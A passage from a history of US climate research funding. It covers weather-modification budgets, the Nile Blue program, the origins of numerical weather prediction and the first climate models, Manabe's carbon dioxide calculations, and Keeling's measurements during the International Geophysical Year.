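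The version that Leith described in print in 1965 could not have calculated greenhouse warming from extra carbon dioxide, because he had fixed in advance the temperatures of the sea and dry land and the rate at which the air at each height lost heat by infrared radiation. He gave up the model in the mid-1960s to work on turbulence. MacCracken and others used a simplified version into the 1980s, for example to study how clearing tropical forests affects the climate. The model mattered most because it showed other groups that realistic simulations were possible.

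### Calling the greenhouse effect "inadvertent"

The 1958 law made the NSF the leading agency for weather modification, but other agencies soon built up their own programs. The Interior Department's program belonged to the Bureau of Reclamation, which supplies water in the dry western states. Changnon and Lambright's *The Rise and Fall of Federal Weather Modification Policy* lists each agency's research spending in millions of dollars. The totals below include small amounts from agencies not shown.

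| Fiscal year | NSF | Interior | Commerce (Weather Bureau and successors) | Defense | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| 1968 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 11.3 |
| 1972 | 5.5 | 6.7 | 3.9 | 1.8 | 18.7 |
| 1975 | 4.7 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 1.1 | 12.4 |
| 1977 | 4.4 | 6.8 | 4.6 | 2.8 | 18.7 |
| 1980 | 1.5 | 9.4 | 5.8 | 0 | 16.8 |
| 1984 | 1.2 | 5.4 | 1.5 | 0 | 8.1 |

The American Institute of Physics gives a slightly higher figure for the early 1970s, more than $20 million a year. By then the NSF was spending almost as much on weather modification as on all its other atmospheric science. Weather modification made up a much smaller share of the whole government's spending on atmospheric research, about 6% in 1977.

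Research on climate change had no budget of its own. In the mid-1960s, federal agencies spent roughly $50 million a year on meteorological research, and only a few percent of that went to climate change. Researchers who worried about greenhouse warming often called it "inadvertent climate modification". According to the American Institute of Physics, diverting a little of the rainmaking money was perhaps their best hope. Hart and Victor, who studied how leading scientists won support for carbon-cycle research and atmospheric modeling between 1957 and 1974, also list weather modification among those scientists' main political strategies.

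The official definition of weather modification research included "inadvertent modification", with the monitoring of atmospheric constituents as an example, so greenhouse research such as Keeling's carbon dioxide measurements could have qualified for funding. But most of the money went to projects that had little to do with carbon dioxide. The NSF's largest included a study of how St. Louis affected its own weather, from 1971 to 1976, and an experiment in suppressing hail in Colorado, which cost more than $20 million over six years.

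### A question at the National Academy

Weather modification helped climate research more directly by leading a committee to consider carbon dioxide. In the mid-1960s the National Academy of Sciences set up a Panel on Weather and Climate Modification to judge which claims about the field were sound. Its members included Teller and Joseph Smagorinsky, who ran the Weather Bureau's laboratory for modeling the atmosphere.

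Smagorinsky recalled in an interview (Weart 1989, *Joseph Smagorinsky*) that while the panel was discussing natural and human causes of change, an NSF official asked whether anyone really knew how carbon dioxide affected the atmosphere. Smagorinsky replied that scientists had made many rough estimates over the years but could now do much better. His laboratory was building a climate model, and its radiation component could be used by itself for an accurate calculation.

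Smagorinsky asked his colleague Syukuro Manabe to do the calculation. Manabe suggested including convection, which Callendar had left out, and calculated the effect of doubling carbon dioxide. The result went into the panel's report. Smagorinsky was recalling a conversation from more than twenty years earlier, so the details may be wrong. If he remembered it correctly, a panel the government wanted mainly for advice on rainmaking prompted one of the most important calculations in climate science.

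In its 1966 report, the panel found no reason for dire warnings about carbon dioxide but recommended watching the buildup closely, noting that the atmosphere "is not a dump of unlimited capacity". Its main conclusion was that research needed more money. It also gave tentative support to some of the claims for cloud seeding.

### What the label cost

The phrase "inadvertent climate modification" made warming seem like another by-product of economic growth, similar to smog, that engineers could deal with when it became a nuisance. In 1965 a panel of the President's Science Advisory Committee warned Lyndon Johnson that carbon dioxide could cause marked changes in climate. The panel suggested spreading reflective material over the oceans as a possible remedy, at about $500 million a year, but did not consider burning less fuel.

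*Years of fracture*, a history of climate engineering, treats the 1965 report as a turning point. Until then, experts had discussed human influence on climate as inadvertent and deliberate modification. The report was the first to treat warming as a problem and deliberate modification as a response to it. But the only response proposed still came from weather control. In 1977 a National Academy panel reviewed several large schemes of this kind, had little optimism about any of them, and thought renewable energy was more practical.

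The label was probably not the main reason for the lack of urgency. Most scientists in the 1960s thought warming would not be a problem for many decades, if ever, and would have thought so whatever they called it. The label did clearer harm by associating the research with rainmaking, which many academic meteorologists had come to despise. In Science for the People's *Weather Modification and War*, a cloud physicist who worked in the field in the 1960s recalled "an odor of charlatanism" and scientists hurrying to retract claims they had made to justify their grants when a destructive storm happened to follow their seeding.

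### Nile Blue

Soviet engineers had been publishing climate schemes since the 1950s. One was to dam the Bering Strait and pump Arctic water into the Pacific, which would draw in warm Atlantic water and melt the ice. Another was to turn Siberian rivers south to irrigate central Asia. Less fresh water would then reach the Arctic Ocean, and its saltier surface might not freeze over in winter. Mikhail Budyko, the leading Soviet climate expert, considered spreading soot on the ice to make it absorb more sunlight. Once the ice melted, the dark water would keep absorbing heat, so the ice might never come back. Budyko warned that nobody could predict the effects of such projects.

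These schemes helped rescue an American climate model. A group at the RAND Corporation, a defense think tank near Los Angeles, was using a model from the University of California, Los Angeles. The research was ordinary science, and the NSF paid for it until around 1970, when opponents of the Vietnam War were attacking anything that looked military and the NSF stopped funding work with open military connections. RAND turned to the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA). ARPA had spent lavishly on a supercomputer, the ILLIAC IV, and needed projects to justify the cost. It gave the climate work millions of dollars, a secret classification and the code name Nile Blue.

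The journalist Sharon Weinberger gives a different account of how the climate program began. In March 1971 the Soviet Union set off three underground nuclear explosions to test whether bombs could dig a canal for one of the river projects. Stephen Lukasik, the agency's director, told her he was alarmed and decided to start the program to work out the possible effects. The American Institute of Physics says RAND was looking for money slightly earlier and describes the Soviet threat as "a plausible rationale". The two accounts are compatible if Lukasik was really worried and the agency also needed work for its computer.

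John Perry, the Air Force meteorologist who ran Nile Blue, had a budget of $3 million. One of his first decisions was to end the program's secrecy, because secrecy would have put off academic scientists, especially during the war. There were already rumors that the agency was trying to alter the weather. A State Department arms control official came to investigate and, Perry recalled, was "very disappointed" to find nothing sinister.

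Another official, Eric Willis, argued that nobody could test a climate model without good information about past climates. Perry was told to spend $400,000 on research on past climates. He knew nothing about the subject, so he telephoned researchers and told them, "I want to give you a lot of money". Warren Wiscombe, then an applied mathematician, credits Nile Blue with turning him into a climate scientist. He remembers "brick walls" between the sciences that the program brought together.

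Nile Blue produced nothing of obvious military value, and ARPA, which funds research only for fixed terms, ended the program in 1976. Military money had kept the RAND model going for a few years, but the model survived in the long run because civilian agencies were willing to take the research back. These were the NSF and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which had absorbed the Weather Bureau. The model moved to a university in Oregon, where it contributed to studies of global warming.

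### Rain over Vietnam

From 1967 to 1972 the Air Force secretly seeded clouds over Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia, hoping that extra rain would turn the North Vietnamese army's supply routes to mud. It flew more than 2,600 missions and used 47,000 silver iodide flares. Fleming puts the cost at about $3.6 million a year, roughly twice what the Defense Department reported spending on weather modification research in 1972. Denton explains in *Ecological Militarism* that secrecy limited attempts to measure the results, and that it remained unclear whether the seeding had worked.

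A newspaper columnist revealed the operation in 1971, but the public did not learn its full extent until 1974. Congress was furious, and the Defense Department had ended nearly all its weather modification research by 1978. Gordon MacDonald, the geophysicist who had chaired the Academy's 1966 panel, told Congress he thought Vietnam had shown that "one can conduct covert operations using a new technology in a democracy" without the people's knowledge.

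The Soviet Union took the issue to the United Nations. In 1976 the General Assembly approved a convention against the hostile use of environmental modification. Governments began signing it in 1977, and it came into force in 1978. The convention allows peaceful research, but by then weather modification had also met opposition in the United States. Victims sued after a disastrous flood followed a government rainmaking operation in South Dakota in 1972, and someone shot at a cloud-seeding plane.

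Federal spending on weather modification fell by a third between 1972 and 1975. It returned to its earlier peak by 1977, though inflation had made each dollar worth much less. By 1984 it had fallen by more than half. Changnon and Lambright, who wanted the government to revive the field, mainly blame poor management. They say no agency took the lead after 1968, and several rushed into expensive field trials before anyone understood clouds well enough. They also point to some successes, including a reliable way to clear cold fog from airports and extra snowfall in western mountains under certain conditions.

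The larger promises failed. A rainfall experiment in Florida seemed to produce large increases in its first phase, but a second phase failed to confirm them. In 2003 the National Research Council still found no "convincing scientific proof" that deliberate weather modification worked.

Climate research did not decline along with weather modification. When the National Academy chose three main directions for atmospheric research in the 1980s, it included climate and left out weather modification. In 1983 the federal government spent about $120 million on climate research and about $10 million on weather modification.

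## How did weather forecasting produce the first climate models?

The first climate models grew out of weather-forecasting programs funded by agencies that mostly wanted better forecasts. Forecasting overlapped with climate research much more than submarine warfare or rainmaking did, because forecasters and climate modelers both need computers to solve the same equations for the movement of air. But a forecasting program of the early 1950s could not simulate climate just by running longer. Modelers first had to add sunlight, infrared radiation and water, which also let them calculate the effect of extra carbon dioxide.

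### A forecast by hand

In the early twentieth century the Norwegian meteorologist Vilhelm Bjerknes argued that meteorologists could use physics to predict the weather. Seven quantities describe the air at any point: its pressure, temperature, density and humidity, and its speed in three directions. Bjerknes listed seven equations that link them, now known as the primitive equations, but nobody could solve them exactly.

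The English scientist Lewis Fry Richardson worked out how to solve the equations that describe the atmosphere approximately. His method was to divide the map into cells, use the differences between neighboring cells to calculate how each would change over a short time, and repeat the calculation from the new values. Forecasters call this numerical weather prediction. Richardson tried it by hand in 1917, while serving as an ambulance driver, and needed six weeks to calculate a few hours of weather over central Europe.

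Richardson's forecast was badly wrong. Lynch (2007), in *The origins of computer weather prediction and climate modeling*, reports that it had the pressure rising by 145 millibars in six hours, about a seventh of normal sea-level pressure, when the real pressure barely changed. Richardson's starting winds and pressures were out of balance, which produced fast waves in the calculation that obscured the weather changes he was trying to predict. When Lynch corrected the imbalance, the same method gave a change of less than one millibar.

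Richardson imagined a stadium of 64,000 people with mechanical calculators, who might just be able to calculate the weather as fast as it happened. Meteorologists lost interest in the method until electronic computers became available.

### The Princeton project

Von Neumann needed hard problems for the computer he was designing at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, and he thought weather forecasting was ideal. He was already simulating nuclear explosions, which involve similar mathematics. The Navy accepted his proposal, and the Meteorology Project began in July 1946. *A Brief History of Atmospheric General Circulation Modeling* (Edwards, 2000) reports that the Weather Bureau and the Air Force also gave grants. The Atomic Energy Commission later added some support. Von Neumann planned to forecast the weather of one region and, if that worked, to simulate the whole atmosphere.

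Jule Charney, who led the group from 1948, simplified the primitive equations to remove the fast waves that had ruined Richardson's forecast but keep the slower movements of the weather. The full equations describe sound waves and gravity waves (ripples in which gravity pulls displaced air back into place) as well as weather. These waves also make the calculation slow, because with Richardson's method the errors grow out of control unless each time step is too short for any wave to cross a whole cell. If the points are 700 km apart and the fastest gravity waves travel at about 300 meters per second, each step must be shorter than 40 minutes. Without them, a wind of 50 meters per second would allow steps of almost four hours.

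For the first forecasts his group simplified the equations further, to a single layer of air and one rule:

d(ζ + f)/dt = 0

Here ζ is how fast the air spins relative to the ground, and f is the spin it has because the Earth rotates, which increases toward the North Pole. Their sum stays the same as the air moves. Air that travels north gains f, so it must lose ζ, and this turns it back toward the south. The equation can therefore produce the large waves in the wind that carry storms across a continent, although it has no terms for sunlight, heat or water.

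In 1950 the group ran the model on the ENIAC, the Army's computer at Aberdeen, Maryland. The grid covered North America with 270 points about 700 km apart, and the computer calculated the weather in three-hour steps. The team made four 24-hour forecasts. Each took about 24 hours, largely because printing and sorting punched cards took so long, so the team was "just able to keep pace with the weather", as the American Institute of Physics quotes them. The forecasts got many of the large features right. Charney later said the group was surprised at how good they were.

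By about 1952 von Neumann and Charney had persuaded the Weather Bureau, the Air Force and the Navy to set up a Joint Numerical Weather Prediction Unit. It opened in Suitland, Maryland, in 1954 and began issuing forecasts in May 1955, a few months after a Swedish group had done so for its own air force. The two- and three-layer models did worse than the single-layer model, which Lynch says was in use when regular operations began in 1958. Computers took more than a decade to beat experienced human forecasters reliably, but the three agencies kept funding the work in the meantime.

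### What a forecast leaves out

Joseph Smagorinsky, who worked with the Princeton group, told Weart that the short-range models of the time treated the atmosphere as if it were coasting. They left out the sunlight that drives the winds and the friction that slows them. This causes little error over a day or two, because moving air keeps moving. Over weeks it makes the model useless, because real winds need sunlight to replace the energy they lose to friction.

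A climate model therefore needs both a source of heat and a way to lose it, because a model that only gains heat will warm forever. Sunlight supplies the heat and infrared radiation takes it away, so the model has to calculate how both pass through the air. It also needs water, which takes up heat when it evaporates from the surface and releases it higher up when it condenses into clouds. Finally, the arithmetic has to remain stable for thousands of steps. At the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), the meteorologist Yale Mintz wanted to build a model quickly, but his colleague Akio Arakawa persuaded him to first find equations that could run for a long time without going wrong.

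In other respects, climate is easier to calculate than weather. A forecast starts from the weather at a particular hour, and any mistake in the starting data grows until the forecast is worthless. A climate is an average that depends mainly on fixed conditions, such as the strength of sunlight and the position of mountains, so a modeler can start from still air at one temperature and wait for a realistic pattern of winds to develop. Smagorinsky pointed out that a climate modeler can also let a calculation take five times longer than planned, while a forecaster has to finish before the weather arrives.

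### Phillips's month of weather

Norman Phillips, a member of the Princeton group, made the first self-sustaining model of the atmosphere. Scientists in Chicago had produced weather-like patterns in a rotating pan of water heated at the rim, and Phillips reasoned that a computer could imitate a hemisphere as the pan had.

Norman Phillips's computer had five kilobytes of memory and a magnetic drum that held another ten. His model had two layers of air on a grid of 17 by 16 points, wrapped into a cylinder, and he heated the half that represented warmer latitudes. He started with a steady wind and small random disturbances. Over about a month of simulated time, a wave 6,000 km long and a plausible jet stream developed. The results settled an old dispute by showing that large eddies carry much of the atmosphere's energy and momentum.

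Phillips finished the model in 1955 and published it in 1956. Historians often call it the first general circulation model, a computer model of the whole atmosphere's motion and heat balance that runs long enough to produce a climate. Smagorinsky recalled that Phillips wanted to know whether the equations could explain the winds, and wasn't thinking about climate.

Von Neumann was so impressed that he called a conference in Princeton in October 1955 and began to look for government money for a long-term project. At his urging, the Weather Bureau created a General Circulation Research Section that year, with Smagorinsky in charge. The section, first housed near the Joint Unit in Suitland, became the Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory (GFDL) in 1963, moved to Princeton in 1968 and later became part of NOAA.

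Smagorinsky saw his job as completing von Neumann's plan with a three-dimensional model of the whole atmosphere based on the primitive equations. He told Weart that the first purpose everyone agreed on was the practical one of extending prediction as far ahead as possible. The second was to understand the present climate and the general circulation. Climate change came up only later, when people realized the models could be used to study it.

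The American Institute of Physics gives less weight to forecasting. It says that meteorologists wanted to model the whole atmosphere mainly to understand it, and could justify the expense by talking about climate control. Both accounts may be right, since one describes what the laboratory offered its funders and the other describes why scientists wanted to work there. Either way, the Weather Bureau was paying for a model that would not improve next-day forecasts for years.

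### Nine layers and a radiation specialist

Smagorinsky's first model had two layers, like Phillips's, but its equations also worked near the equator, where Phillips's broke down. He then decided to build a nine-layer model extending from the air near the ground into the stratosphere, the dry, stable region that begins roughly 10 to 15 km up.

In the late 1950s Joseph Smagorinsky recruited Syukuro Manabe, a young meteorologist from Tokyo, and asked him to work on radiation. Anyone calculating how infrared radiation leaves the atmosphere has to include carbon dioxide. *Numerical Results from a Nine-Level General Circulation Model of the Atmosphere* (Smagorinsky, Manabe and Holloway, 1965) lists it with ozone and water vapor among the gases whose radiation the nine layers had to represent. Manabe had been interested in carbon dioxide for years because it affects the planet's heat balance, not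 because he was worried about the future climate.

By 1965 the group had a model of one hemisphere with no geography. It treated land and sea as a single damp surface that could not store heat. The model still produced rising air near the equator, a belt of subtropical deserts and a recognizable stratosphere, although many details were wrong.

Steady support from the Weather Bureau gave Manabe a large staff of programmers, so he could concentrate on the structure of the models. Mintz had similar ambitions at UCLA but sometimes struggled to get computer time. Mintz's 1965 list of possible uses for his model included long-range forecasting and artificial climate control, but not the greenhouse effect.

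### Möller's problem

In 1963 the German physicist Fritz Möller tried to calculate the effect of doubling carbon dioxide, allowing for the extra water vapor that warmer air can hold. He found that small changes in his assumptions gave very different answers. *How a 1967 study greatly influenced climate change science* (Mitchell, 2015) quotes his conclusion that the carbon dioxide theory of climate change "becomes very questionable". Möller visited Manabe and told him about the problem. Manabe soon had another reason to work on it, because a question about carbon dioxide on the National Academy's weather modification panel led Smagorinsky to ask him for a calculation.

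Jeevanjee, Held and Ramaswamy (2022) explain in *Manabe's Radiative–Convective Equilibrium* that Möller went wrong by balancing the heat arriving at and leaving the ground, as Callendar and Plass had done, without allowing for changes in convection. If the ground gets much warmer than the air just above it, rising air and evaporation quickly carry the extra heat away. A one-degree difference between ground and air changes these flows about ten times as much as one degree of warming throughout the lower atmosphere changes the planet's heat loss to space. The ground and the lower atmosphere therefore have to warm together. How much they warm depends on the balance between the sunlight the planet absorbs and the infrared radiation it sends to space.

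### One column of air

Manabe did not need the full nine-layer model to calculate this balance. He used a single column of air to represent the average for the whole globe. He had built the column with Robert Strickler, mainly to test the radiation code for the larger model, and they published it in 1964. *Radiative-Convective Models*, a teaching text on the method, describes a column divided into 18 layers. The calculation, which Manabe carried out with Richard Wetherald, goes as follows:

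1. Calculate how much sunlight and infrared radiation each layer absorbs and how much infrared it emits, and warm or cool the layer accordingly.
2. Check how quickly the temperature falls with height. Wherever it falls by more than 6.5 °C per kilometer, move heat upward until it falls by exactly that much, without changing the total energy.
3. Adjust the water vapor to the new temperatures.
4. Repeat until the column sends as much energy to space as it absorbs from the sun.
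5. Double the carbon dioxide, do it all again and compare the two final temperatures at the ground.

The second step, convective adjustment, uses a crude rule instead of simulating the rising air and storms that carry heat upward. The rule relies on the observation that, on average, they keep the temperature falling by about 6.5 °C per kilometer of altitude. In one of the 1964 experiments, the ground reached about 60 °C with radiation alone and 27 °C with convective adjustment.

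The third step depends on what happens to humidity when the air warms. Relative humidity is the amount of water vapor in the air as a share of the most the air can hold. Air can hold about 7% more water vapor for each degree of warming, so if relative humidity stays the same, warmer air contains more vapor. Manabe and Wetherald assumed that relative humidity would stay the same, pointing out that it changes little between summer and winter, although the temperature changes a great deal.

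They published the results as *Thermal Equilibrium of the Atmosphere with a Given Distribution of Relative Humidity* (1967). According to Mitchell, doubling carbon dioxide from 300 to 600 parts per million warmed the ground by 1.3 °C with absolute humidity fixed and by 2.4 °C with relative humidity fixed. These figures agree with the paper's summary, which describes the surface temperature as almost twice as sensitive when relative humidity was fixed.

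The two results show how strong the water-vapor feedback is. The first 1.3 °C of warming adds enough vapor to cause about another 0.6 °C, which adds enough vapor for a further 0.3 °C, and so on. Each round is about 46% as large as the one before, so the total is:

1.3 °C ÷ (1 − 0.46) ≈ 2.4 °C

The series converges because each round is smaller than the last. Möller's extreme results disappeared once the calculation included convection and the balance at the top of the atmosphere.

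Earlier scientists had already used most of these ideas, but never all of them together. Jeevanjee and colleagues compare the main calculations:

| Calculation | Includes convection | Balances heat at the top of the atmosphere | Uses detailed absorption data | Fixes relative humidity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hulburt, 1931 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Callendar, 1938 | No | No | Yes | No |
| Plass, 1956 | No | No | Yes | No |
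| Möller, 1963 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Manabe and Strickler, 1964 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Manabe and Wetherald, 1967 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Manabe and Wetherald also found that extra carbon dioxide cools the stratosphere. With no convection there, the temperature depends on ozone, which warms the air by absorbing sunlight, and carbon dioxide, which cools it by emitting infrared radiation to space. Adding carbon dioxide increases that emission, so the temperature falls. This result later helped scientists identify the cause of global warming, because a brighter sun would warm the lower atmosphere without cooling the upper stratosphere. Satellites and other instruments have since measured the cooling, although ozone loss caused part of it.

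Like Plass's, the warming figure was close to modern estimates partly by luck. The column left out two feedbacks that increase warming, from changes in cloud and from melting snow and ice, but errors in the radiation calculation, which Manabe later corrected, happened to make up for them. The method was still much sounder than Plass's, and later models have generally supported the assumption about relative humidity. According to the American Institute of Physics, the geochemist Wallace Broecker said the paper persuaded him that warming was a real concern. In 2015 climate scientists polled by the website Carbon Brief chose it as the most influential paper in their field.

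The Weather Bureau's laboratory had already built, for other reasons, nearly everything needed to calculate the effect of doubling carbon dioxide. A model of the present atmosphere has to include the present amount of carbon dioxide, so doubling it means changing one number and running the program again. Forecasting did not require the second run, but it took little extra work, and Smagorinsky was free to ask for it.

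### An ocean that takes centuries

Smagorinsky realized within a few years of starting the laboratory that he would need a model of the ocean, which stores far more heat than the air. In 1961, after failing to recruit two other scientists, he hired Kirk Bryan, a meteorologist who had been working at an oceanographic institution.

Combining the two models was difficult because air and water change at different speeds. The model atmosphere settled in about a year of simulated time, while the ocean took centuries. The laboratory's Univac 1108 took 45 minutes to simulate one day of the atmosphere, so a century would have taken about three years of nonstop computing.

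To save computing time, Manabe and Bryan (1969), in *Climate Calculations with a Combined Ocean-Atmosphere Model*, ran their atmosphere and ocean models at different rates, pairing each simulated year of the atmosphere with 100 years of the ocean. The models exchanged heat, water and the force of the wind as they ran. Manabe and Bryan also left out the seasons and simulated only a third of the globe, with one simple block each of land and sea. The run took about 1,200 hours.

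Even then the ocean had not settled. Its average temperature was still rising by 1.3 °C per century, and Bryan wrote that "in one sense" the experiment was a failure. Late in the analysis they also found that they had mistakenly multiplied the force of the wind on the water by an extra factor. A shorter run without the mistake changed some temperatures by 1 or 2 °C but left the main pattern intact. The ocean clearly affected the simulated climate. When cold water rose to the surface near the equator, rainfall over the tropical sea dropped sharply, and currents carried enough warm water toward the poles to increase rainfall along the continent's east coast.

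A forecast for the next few days can treat the sea's temperature as fixed, so the Weather Bureau had little immediate use for this work. Manabe and Bryan thanked Smagorinsky for suggesting the study. He could support it because his laboratory was assigned to model the general circulation, which depends on the ocean, rather than to issue forecasts. By 1975 Manabe and Bryan had a version with rough outlines of the real continents. It ran for fifty days without a break and produced deserts in the Sahara and the American Southwest.

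### Doubling carbon dioxide in three dimensions

The same year, Manabe and Wetherald published *Effects of Doubling the CO2 Concentration on the Climate* (1975), the first calculation of the effects of doubled carbon dioxide in a full general circulation model. The model's atmosphere had nine layers and moved in three dimensions, but its surface was still very simple. Half was land and half was a "swamp", a wet surface that supplied moisture but had no currents and stored no heat. The modelers held the clouds fixed because nobody knew how clouds would change.

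The average warming was larger than in the single-column model, at around 3.5 °C according to the American Institute of Physics. Unlike the single-column model, the new model also showed where the warming would happen. High latitudes warmed most, because retreating snow left darker ground that absorbed more sunlight, and the cold, stable air near the poles kept the extra heat close to the surface. Evaporation and rainfall increased globally, but the soil dried out in some regions.

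Manabe and Wetherald wrote that it was "not advisable to take too seriously" the exact numbers. They had compared two finished climates without simulating the change from one to the other. Without a real ocean, the model also could not show how long the warming would take. The Nimbus 3 satellite provided some reassurance, because its measurements of how much sunlight the Earth reflects at each latitude agreed fairly well with the model's results.

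### What forecasters got back

Forecasters eventually benefited from the climate models, though Smagorinsky said this was largely an accident. Around 1960 most meteorologists believed nobody could predict the weather more than about two days ahead. His group wanted to test the nine-layer model and thought that if it could reproduce the atmosphere over long periods, it should also work over short ones. They started it from real weather and ran it for a day or two. Once, when Smagorinsky went on vacation, nobody switched the model off and it ran to four days. The forecast was still partly right.

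The group improved the model and tried longer forecasts. In *Experimental Extended Predictions with a Nine-Level Hemispheric Model*, Miyakoda, Smagorinsky and colleagues (1969) describe two-week forecasts from real weather in January 1964 and January 1966. For the 1964 case, they compared several versions of the model. The first included mountains but no radiation and no exchange of heat or moisture with the surface. The second added these processes and the contrast between land and sea. Forecasts near sea level improved considerably, and the model predicted the formation of new storms. It also produced five times as much rain and snow as the first version, mostly because water could now evaporate from tropical seas.

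They measured accuracy using the height at which air pressure falls to 500 millibars, about half its value at sea level. They compared the predicted changes in this height across the map with the actual changes. The correlation between the two, which would be 1 for a perfect forecast and about 0 for a useless one, stayed above 0.5 for 13 days in one case and 9 days in the other.

The model was tested on only two winter cases. It became too cold, and its high- and low-pressure systems faded after six to eight days. But it was already fast enough to be useful. It took about 10 hours to compute each day of forecast, on a grid with 5,025 points in each of nine layers. The ENIAC had taken 24 hours for each day of forecast, with 270 points in one layer.

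The additions helped because they affect the weather as well as the climate. A storm that exists today will mostly follow the existing winds for a day or two. Next week's storms have not formed yet, and their strength depends on how much heat and moisture the air picks up in the meantime, so forecasting them requires the physics of a climate model.

Weather services adopted the results over the next decade. According to Smagorinsky, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts was set up because of evidence that forecasts could be useful for 10 to 14 days, and it began by using his laboratory's methods for representing processes such as radiation and condensation. He was describing his own group's influence and may have overstated it. The Centre issued its first regular forecasts on August 1, 1979. In the mid-1970s, the US Navy's forecasting centers in Monterey, California, received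 a version of the UCLA general circulation model, which became the basis of their regular forecasting system. This was about thirty years after the Navy had agreed to pay for von Neumann's project.

Climate models helped to lengthen forecasts, but so did better computers and observations. Once forecasts had economic value up to three days ahead, governments had more reason to pay for the weather balloons, satellites and computers that climate modelers also needed.

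## How did climate research move from military to civilian funders?

In the United States, civilian agencies took over much of the funding for basic climate research during the 1960s. They could afford to because Congress had raised their budgets, largely out of fear of the Soviet Union. When Congress told the armed services in 1969 to stop paying for research they did not need, many climate researchers already had other funding.

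### A polar year for the whole planet

The International Geophysical Year (IGY) ran from July 1957 to December 1958. According to NASA's *65 Years Ago*, scientists from 67 countries worked together in 11 fields to observe the Earth, its atmosphere and the sun's effects on both.

*The Genesis of the International Geophysical Year* (Korsmo, 2007) traces the idea for the Year to a dinner at the physicist James Van Allen's house in Maryland in April 1950. Two of the guests, the British geophysicist Sydney Chapman and the American radio engineer Lloyd Berkner, wanted to repeat the "polar years" of 1882–83 and 1932–33, when several countries had made joint observations. Chapman pointed out that the sun would be at its most active in 1957–58, which settled the date. International scientific societies later widened the plan from the poles to the whole planet.

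Berkner also knew what the armed services wanted. He had been executive secretary of the board that coordinated their research, and its panels and working groups had looked into every IGY topic five to ten years before the IGY. In 1950, for example, one panel asked for a chain of stations from Canada to South America to study the ionosphere, the electrically charged upper air that affects radio signals. Two years later the IGY plans included two more chains, through Europe and the Far East. The Navy expected the decisive battles of a future war in waters such as the Norwegian and Barents Seas, so it needed to know about sea ice.

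Military planners wanted data from the whole world, and no country could collect them alone. Goossen explains that scientists therefore promoted the work as non-political cooperation, although it had direct uses in submarine and missile warfare. Many geophysical measurements were still secret, yet the organizers of the International Geophysical Year required countries to share the data they collected for it freely. They set up data centers in the United States, the Soviet Union and elsewhere, which were supposed to admit any researcher who came. The two superpowers never agreed on how much satellite data to exchange.

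When the National Security Council approved an American satellite for the IGY in May 1955, its unstated aims were prestige and "freedom of space", according to NASA's *Announcement of first artificial satellite*. A scientific satellite would help establish that countries could send spacecraft over each other's territory. The American Institute of Physics says the satellites were meant chiefly for gathering military intelligence.

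The American IGY money was formally civilian. Congress gave it to the National Science Foundation, which committed about $15 million of it in fiscal 1957, according to its *Seventh Annual Report* (1957). The money was also temporary, because the American committee had promised Congress to end the program in 1958 and not ask for more.

### The young man with the machine

Charles David Keeling started measuring carbon dioxide before the International Geophysical Year, as a young researcher at the California Institute of Technology. In 1954 his research director, Samuel Epstein, asked the Southern California Air Pollution Foundation to pay for a survey of carbon dioxide around California. Car and oil companies had created the foundation a year earlier to study smog. Epstein's application mentioned that changes in carbon dioxide might affect the climate, but the American Institute of Physics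 doubts that this influenced the foundation. The Atomic Energy Commission also funded Keeling through a contract because it was interested in isotopes in the air.

At about the same time, a network of 15 stations in Scandinavia was recording carbon dioxide levels that varied by day and place. Keeling used a more accurate method, freezing the carbon dioxide out of each air sample with liquid nitrogen and measuring its pressure with a device adapted from a 1916 paper. Away from cities, he kept finding about 315 parts per million, even near plants if he sampled on a sunny day. If the air had a stable background level, a few good stations might be enough to detect a change in it.

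Harry Wexler, the Weather Bureau's director of research, invited Keeling to Washington early in 1956. Keeling (1978), in *The Influence of Mauna Loa Observatory on the Development of Atmospheric CO2*, recalled that the interview lasted 15 minutes. Keeling suggested measuring CO2 continuously at the Bureau's site on Mauna Loa, a volcano in Hawaii, and Wexler decided to seek International Geophysical Year money for it. Roger Revelle, whose research had raised the question of how much CO2 the sea could absorb, then hired Keeling to run the measurements from Scripps.

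Most of the IGY planners who heard about the plan thought it wasteful, because it required infrared analyzers designed for factories, and even the manufacturer did not claim they were accurate enough. The planners thought cheap chemical methods would do if carbon dioxide really varied as much as the Scandinavian readings suggested. But the IGY had plenty of money, and Wexler found enough for Keeling to buy four analyzers. Much of the early Weather Bureau money went into these and a laboratory for calibrating them, according to Sundquist and Keeling (2009), in *The Mauna Loa Carbon Dioxide Record*.

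Revelle wanted surveys from ships and aircraft to come first, and he delayed Keeling's trip to Hawaii by not signing the travel orders. With the IGY nearing its end, Wexler sent another meteorologist, who helped install the analyzer on Mauna Loa in March 1958.

Revelle and others hoped the IGY would provide a reliable baseline for comparison with carbon dioxide measurements 10 or 20 years later. Nobody expected to see a rise during the IGY itself, but the readings were so regular that two years were enough to show one. In *The Concentration and Isotopic Abundances of Carbon Dioxide in the Atmosphere*, Keeling (1960) reported a rise of about 1.3 parts per million a year at the South Pole and between 0.5 and 1.2 over the northern Pacific. He also found that carbon dioxide in the northern hemisphere fell each summer and recovered each winter, probably because plants take it up as they grow.

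If all the carbon dioxide from burning fuel had stayed in the air, the level would have risen by about 1.4 parts per million a year. The South Pole figure was so close to this that the oceans seemed to be absorbing nothing. Keeling warned against that conclusion. The seasonal swings in the north were several times larger than the yearly rise, so a small change in whatever caused them could have hidden the oceans' effect. Later measurements supported his caution by showing that only a little over half of the gas stayed in the air.

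Keeling's paper acknowledged support from the NSF, the Weather Bureau and the ONR. An Air Force squadron had collected the samples from aircraft, and work in Antarctica depended on Navy transport and supplies. The project therefore had some civilian support but still had military help. When the IGY money ran low in late 1958, Suess's spare funds kept the measurements going while Keeling sought a grant from the NSF, whose budget was growing fast.

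### What Sputnik paid for

Congress created the NSF in 1950 but gave it only $3.5 million for its first full year of operation. At the time, agencies with their own missions, such as the Navy and the AEC, paid for most of the basic research.

On October 4, 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, as part of its International Geophysical Year program. Many Americans took it as proof that Soviet missiles could reach them and that Soviet science was ahead. Congress more than doubled the National Science Foundation (NSF) appropriation for the fiscal year beginning the following July. The NSF gives these figures in millions of dollars, with administration included in the totals.

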